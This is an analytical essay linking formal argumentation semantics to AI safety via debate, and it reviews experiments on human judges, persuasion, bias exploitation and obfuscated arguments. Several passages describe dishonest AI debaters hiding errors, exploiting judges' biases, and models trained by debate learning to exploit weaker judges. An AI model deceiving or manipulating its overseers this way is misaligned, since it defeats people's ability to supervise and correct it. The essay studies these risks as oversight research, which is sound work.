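A standard needs reasons that do not depend on how many people already follow it, such as a proof that accepted conclusions never contradict each other, or a connection to a system of reasoning with its own justification. *Satisfying Rationality Postulates of Structured Argumentation Through Deductive Support* (2026) continues this kind of work. A standard must also reflect the arguments' content. Prakken and de Winter object to Grossi and Modgil's preference for two defenders over one, because the single defender may rest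 on facts that nobody can challenge, while the two defenders are both open to attack.

Researchers already use acceptance semantics as standards. *ArgGYM* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning with rules that have exceptions, uses ASPIC+ to generate the answers it counts as correct, mostly under grounded semantics. It compared these answers with those of a separate program on 11,400 evaluations and found complete agreement. The agreement is good evidence that the answers follow from the chosen rules, but it does not show that a careful reasoner should prefer grounded semantics.

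A theory meant to predict how people evaluate arguments should be judged by how well it predicts new people's responses to new arguments, compared with simple alternatives such as always choosing the most popular answer. Whether those responses are reasonable doesn't matter for this purpose. The experimenters in Argentina wanted to test value-based frameworks as a description of how people evaluate arguments. According to *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength*, they also wanted insights that could improve the frameworks as a norm. The prediction failed when eight of nine students rejected an argument that was acceptable under the theory. To justify changing the norm, the experimenters would also need to explain why rejecting the argument was reasonable.

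People can also use an argumentation framework to record the objections and replies in a debate, without letting a semantics decide the outcome. This is in the spirit of Wheeler's *Applied Logic without Psychologism*, which treats logic as a language for representing things and rejects the idea that it supplies norms for reasoning as such.

Prakken's requirement that concepts be natural applies to interfaces, but an interface must also help people do something better than they could without it. *ArgRE* (2026) describes a system that uses formal argumentation to resolve conflicts when AI agents negotiate software requirements. Three raters gave its justifications an average score of 4.32, compared with 3.07 for those from a simpler method. This suggests the raters found the justifications meaningful, but they could have done so even if the system had chosen the wrong requirements.

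Researchers could run a stronger test by giving readers debates about questions with known answers and randomly assigning each reader to plain text, a bipolar graph or a diagram that shows support inside each argument. This would provide the comparison that Prakken found missing from the flu experiment. Researchers would have to score readers on whether their answers were correct, because a reader who agreed with the semantics might only have learnt to follow the arrows.

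## What this evidence means for people who judge AI debates

Some researchers want people to supervise AI systems by judging arguments between them, even on questions the judges could not answer alone. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge and rewarding the one that wins. If honest arguments usually win, the systems should learn to be honest, even when they know far more than the judge.

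Both systems see a question and state an answer. They may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. They take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that whether this is true is an empirical question.

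In one of their examples, two systems, Alice and Bob, advise someone on a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. This is a chain of attacks like Ralph's, with one more link. Bob's reply is in, so Alice's objection is out, Bali is in and Alaska is out. Bob wins unless Alice has another reply.

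A complete case would compare every argument for every destination, which is too much for anyone to read. A debate instead follows a single line of argument. If Alice had a better objection to Bali than the passport, she would have used it, so the line the judge sees is evidence about the arguments that were left out.

### What a judge has to do

The table sets four things that this asks of a judge beside the closest finding from the experiments on argumentation frameworks.

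| The judge must | Closest finding |
|---|---|
| See which claim a reply attacks | At no step did more than half the readers of the first flu debate see all the intended attacks. |
| Lower her belief in a refuted claim | In Dubai, mean confidence in a claim fell from 5.9 to 4.0 out of 7 when an objection appeared. |
| Restore that belief if the refutation fails | Mean confidence then rose only to 5.2. |
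| Give up a prior belief when the evidence is against it | Seven of 40 readers agreed throughout that hospital staff do not need flu shots, despite two correct replies. |

A judge only has to pick a winner, so incomplete recovery matters only if it changes which answer she prefers. It could do so in a close debate. Suppose a true answer and a false answer attack each other, and the liar raises one objection to the true answer, which the honest debater refutes. Dung's semantics treat the two answers as still tied. Under the h-categoriser, the refuted objection keeps a strength of 0.5, so the strengths $t$ of the true answer and $f$ of the false one are

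$$t = \frac{1}{1 + f + 0.5} \approx 0.46, \qquad f = \frac{1}{1 + t} \approx 0.69.$$

Without the objection, both would be about 0.62. A judge whose confidence followed this formula would side with the liar because of an objection she had seen fail. The Dubai participants recovered more of their confidence than the formula predicts, so the real effect is probably smaller.

The debate rules also conflict with acceptance semantics by letting a debater win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, even if the opponent gave several. Suppose Bob recommends Bali because the beaches are nicer and the flights are cheap, and Alice shows that the flights are expensive. In an attack graph, the argument about beaches is still accepted and still counts in Bali's favour, but under the debate rules Bob should lose. This rule lets a debate follow one line of argument. Irving and colleagues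 expected that some judges would find it unintuitive and go on believing the argument that still stood. For cases that combine several pieces of weak evidence, they suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if it is overstated.

We can't assume the findings in the table apply to AI debate, because the participants had a different task. The Dubai texts were fixed and dealt with matters like phone bills, and nobody chose the replies to win. A debater who expects the judge to mistake the target of a reply can name the target. Readers of the flu debates couldn't look anything up or question the speakers, but a judge may be able to ask for a source. Polberg and Hunter asked these readers how far they agreed with each statement, not which side was correct, and a person who knows that one side is wrong may read more critically.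 To find out how well people judge AI debates, researchers have to test judges on questions with known answers.

### When debaters know something the judge does not

The early tests used reading comprehension. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a long text to write one convincing argument for the correct answer to a question and one for an incorrect answer. People who had not read the full text then tried to pick the correct answer. The arguments did not make them more accurate, but passages that a person had selected from the text did.

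Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counterarguments because a single statement from each side leaves no room for refutation. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, they found that judges performed about equally well with and without the arguments. However, the judges could skim the text within a time limit, so the writers did not know much more than the judges did.

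Later experiments hid the text from the judge and often compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debate outperformed consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where only the debaters could read the text. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* that human judges reached up to 88 per cent accuracy in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), which used language models as debaters.

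Debaters who have read a text hidden from the judge can show her evidence she could not get otherwise. This evidence may explain much of the improvement, since selected passages helped judges in the first experiment even though arguments did not. Carro and colleagues also note that when debaters had no information hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently improve on asking the judge directly. The judges in that case were language models, so the result may not hold for people.

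### Judges who begin with an opinion

A judge of a real debate may already hold a view on the subject. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to evaluate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. To study the effect of such beliefs, Rahman and colleagues (not Rahwan's group, which ran the Dubai studies) recruited 34 Americans with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical views. Participants judged whether factual claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. They answered before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o. The AI systems could cite scientific sources, and participants could question the systems. The results cover 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

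Carro and colleagues chose subjects that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and arranged for about half the judges in each group to start with a false general belief. One debate was about whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or merely supported exploratory research. Someone who thinks no supersonic aircraft ever existed is likely to choose the second answer. The debaters were two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and each spoke three times for at most 100 words. Each judge took part in only one session.

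The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after each kind of session.

| Study and judges | Debate: before | Debate: after | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, all | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3 | 57.6 | 51.3 | 48.8 |

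In the COVID-19 study, judges' final answers were 10 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy (p < .01). Most of this advantage came from judges with mainstream views, for whom the difference was 15.2 points, partly because consultancy made them less accurate. They switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 22.9 per cent of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6 per cent of debates. For sceptical judges, the difference was 4.7 points and not statistically significant (p = .2), though their accuracy rose by 7 points after debate.

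Debate changed some firmly held opinions, but not most. After a debate, 61.5 per cent of judges who began with a wrong answer and low confidence (below 40 on a scale from 0 to 100) switched to the right answer, compared with 33.3 per cent of those who began at least 70 per cent confident in a wrong answer.

The comparison with consultancy depends on how often the adviser is honest. Rahman and colleagues assigned the consultant's side at random, so about half the time it argued for a false answer. From their counts, one can calculate that judges were right in about 84 per cent of sessions with a correct consultant and 37 per cent of those with an incorrect one. If judges would rely just as much on a consultant that was right in a share $h$ of cases, their accuracy would be

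$$0.84h + 0.37(1 - h).$$

This reaches the 70 per cent accuracy of debate when $h$ is about 0.7. A single adviser that is right more often than that would do better than debate in this setting, and many AI systems are probably that reliable on ordinary factual questions. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studied judges who knew that their AI system was usually, but not always, correct, and found that giving them useful help was not straightforward. For safety, however, deception is a greater concern than average reliability. An adviser with a reason to deceive could be right about everything the judge can check and lie only where it matters, whereas a debate at least gives an opponent the chance to object.

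The gain in the study by Carro and colleagues is larger, at 16 points, and statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = .028). But these judges started well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The percentages correspond to 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 afterwards. Coin tosses would give at least 53 correct answers about 9 per cent of the time. The evidence that debate moved people away from mistaken first answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it brought them above chance. The difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy, about 9 points in groups of 92 and 80, could also easily be due to chance.

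A separate group of judges read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same subject. After the debate, 58.4 per cent answered correctly, almost the same as in the main group, which Carro and colleagues take to suggest that the benefit carries over. It may, but this result was not reliably above chance either. The confidence interval for the difference between the groups ran from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the result does not show that the two groups were equally accurate.

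Irving and colleagues had suggested a majority vote among several judges as one remedy for belief bias. Carro and colleagues tested this by combining individual verdicts. When they weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debates to 65.3 per cent afterwards. Having the judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, as 63.0 per cent were right before discussion and 62.2 per cent after it. Confident verdicts were also more reliable. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3 per cent of all verdicts after the debate were correct, compared with 74.0 per cent of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Supervisors could therefore set aside the less confident verdicts, though this would leave many questions undecided.

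Replacing human judges with weaker AI models would save time, but debate did not consistently help the models in this study. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, although the fall was not statistically significant (p = .068).

### Verdicts that follow presentation

An attack graph doesn't show how a debater phrases an argument, but phrasing may affect the verdict. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with detective stories that have a known culprit. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, using only facts from the story. The 369 judges had not read the story, and each received an extra 50 cents for identifying the culprit.

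In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a known bias. The rewritten arguments were longer, used jargon, contained logical fallacies or relied on the extra weight people give to what they hear first. The researchers rewrote the honest side in some debates and the dishonest side in others. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant.

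Liu and colleagues first tried each rewritten debate on six language models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away, so the debates they kept are not typical examples of rhetoric. The experiment is therefore a reasonable test of whether a debater who looks for a judge's weaknesses can find some, but not of how often style decides a debate. Training would also push debaters to exploit such weaknesses, because it rewards whatever wins. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which models trained through debate learned to exploit the weaker model that judged them, even though accuracy on mathematical problems improved.

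Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order. But the study used only four stories, and within each story the same side always spoke first. The honest side spoke first in two of them, so the difference could also be because those two mysteries were easier to solve.

If the two groups were about the same size, judges were right only slightly more than half the time overall. The debates may still have helped, because no group tried to identify the culprit without one, and Liu and colleagues had deliberately chosen innocent suspects whom readers of the original puzzles tended to blame. More encouragingly, judges who cited physical evidence in their explanations were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those who relied on other considerations,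 such as motive. More careful judges may simply have been more likely to mention evidence, but the pattern fits the earlier finding that passages from the text helped readers when arguments did not.

### Persuasion is not accuracy

AI systems have also become very good at changing people's minds, but persuading judges doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. If an adviser convinces every judge of whichever side it takes, the judges are right exactly as often as the adviser is. AI debate depends on true answers being easier to defend than false ones, and making both debaters more persuasive doesn't necessarily change how much easier they are to defend.

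Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured only persuasion. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with one persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a conversation about something else, and AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more. No opponent replied to the persuader. Whether to support each policy had no correct answer, so we cannot learn from the results whether participants ended up with more accurate views.

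The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much information they provided. Their messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to similar lengths and speeds, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The limit also reduced the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the average number of such claims, true or false, accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how far people's views moved. The average number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent.

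Most importantly for AI debate, participants hardly noticed false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. In a debate, an opponent could point out false claims, but a debater who makes 37 claims in one conversation can easily make more than an opponent can refute in a few turns. The rule that a single exposed flaw decides the debate would help if judges followed it. A word limit, like the 100 words per turn that Carro and colleagues allowed, would also reduce the number of claims. But it would restrict the honest debater too, and we can't tell from the persuasion experiment which side would lose more.

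The effects had largely worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, with the AI's effect down from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading would not protect an AI debate, because the judge gives the verdict straight away and the system learns from it.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) comes closer to the question by comparing language models that argued for true and false claims. True claims were more persuasive than false ones when the listener was already confident of the truth, but the two were equally persuasive when the listener was unsure. People supervising an AI system that knows more than they do will often be unsure. They may also be confident and wrong, as participants were in 45 per cent of the initial answers they gave with at least 90 per cent confidence. In one experiment, arguing for the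 truth helped language models less than it helped human persuaders.

### Errors that neither debater can find

Even an unbiased and attentive judge can fail if the honest debater cannot show her where the error is. Irving and colleagues use counting primes to explain how a debate should find errors. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. Bob asks her for separate counts of the two halves. She says there are 15 up to 50, which is right, and 11 above 50, which is one too many. Bob disputes the upper half, Alice divides it again, and after at most seven divisions they disagree about a single number. If that number is 91, which Alice claims is prime, the judge only has to check that it is 7 times 13.

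This works because Bob can tell at each stage which half contains the mistake. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that, in tests with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the problem of obfuscated arguments and had no solution to it.

Suppose Alice makes an argument with 100 steps, exactly one of which is wrong. Bob knows that the conclusion is false, but neither he nor Alice can find the faulty step. If he challenges a step at random, he has a 1 per cent chance of choosing the faulty one. Otherwise, Alice successfully defends a correct step, and it looks to the judge as if Bob has lost. Knowing that there is an error somewhere does not give him an attack on any particular step. In an attack graph, all 100 steps are therefore accepted, and so is the conclusion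 unless Bob has a separate argument against it.

Debaters may have to break an argument into smaller parts. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation can be short in the form an AI system uses but far too long to write out in steps a person could check. The debaters must then divide it into subproblems and explore only some of them, which gives a dishonest debater the chance to hide an error.

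*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes that Bob estimate the probability that each of Alice's answers is right, instead of having to identify a wrong one. Alice still divides the problem into parts and answers each one. In the example, Bob can give every step a 99 per cent probability of being right. Over 100 steps, that amounts to one expected error, which is enough to reject a conclusion that needs every step to be right. To beat him, Alice would have to show that one of his estimates is wrong, which she cannot do because she does not know where the error is either. The proof relies on computational indistinguishability, which means roughly that no efficient procedure can distinguish Bob's estimates from the truth.

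The epistemic approach can represent Bob's position. If he assigns a probability of 1/100 to each set that contains all but one of the 100 steps, then he believes each step to degree 0.99, but the probability that all of them hold is 0. A judge might find this reasoning strange. Irving and colleagues warned that people often have difficulty with probabilistic arguments, as most participants did in the experiment about Linda. The theorem is about what efficient algorithms can do, so it does not establish whether people would judge these debates well.

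### Graphs that a judge can change

A graph might help judges who lose track of which reply attacks which claim. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024) describes a system in which a language model builds such a graph by writing arguments for and against a claim, and sometimes arguments for and against those arguments. A graded semantics such as DF-QuAD then computes the claim's strength. The system classifies the claim as true if its final strength is at least 0.5, according to *MArgE* (2025), which applies the idea to several language models at once.

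A person who disagrees with the result can see where it came from and change it. Suppose the claim that cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones starts at 0.5, with one supporting argument of strength 0.6 and one attacking argument of strength 0.8. DF-QuAD gives the claim a strength of 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, so the system classifies it as false. If the person thinks the attacking argument relies on a poor study and lowers the argument's strength to 0.5, the claim rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and the system classifies it as true. The person could also reject an argument as irrelevant.

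The graphs did not consistently make the models themselves more accurate. On one set of claims, the model Mixtral was right 77 per cent of the time when asked directly and 81 per cent with a graph one level deep, while Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 78 to 73 per cent. These graphs used an estimated starting strength. When it was fixed at 0.5, graphs of the same depth were less accurate than direct questions for all four models tested on these claims.

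None of this shows that such graphs make human judges more accurate, since the figures measure the accuracy of language models. The judges recruited by Parrish, Rahman, Carro, Liu and their colleagues read ordinary text. The students in the Belgrade experiments did see graphs, which helped them follow formal principles. But a judge can follow those principles perfectly and still choose the wrong answer if the graph contains false arguments or omits a good one.

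Letting judges change the graph could also bring back the prior beliefs that debate should help them overcome. In the mask example, the user corrected the system by lowering the strength of a bad argument. Someone certain of a false claim could do the same to a good argument against it, and the formula would then give the verdict they wanted. A useful trial would let judges edit graphs for claims with known answers, and count how often their edits corrected a wrong verdict and how often they made a right one wrong.
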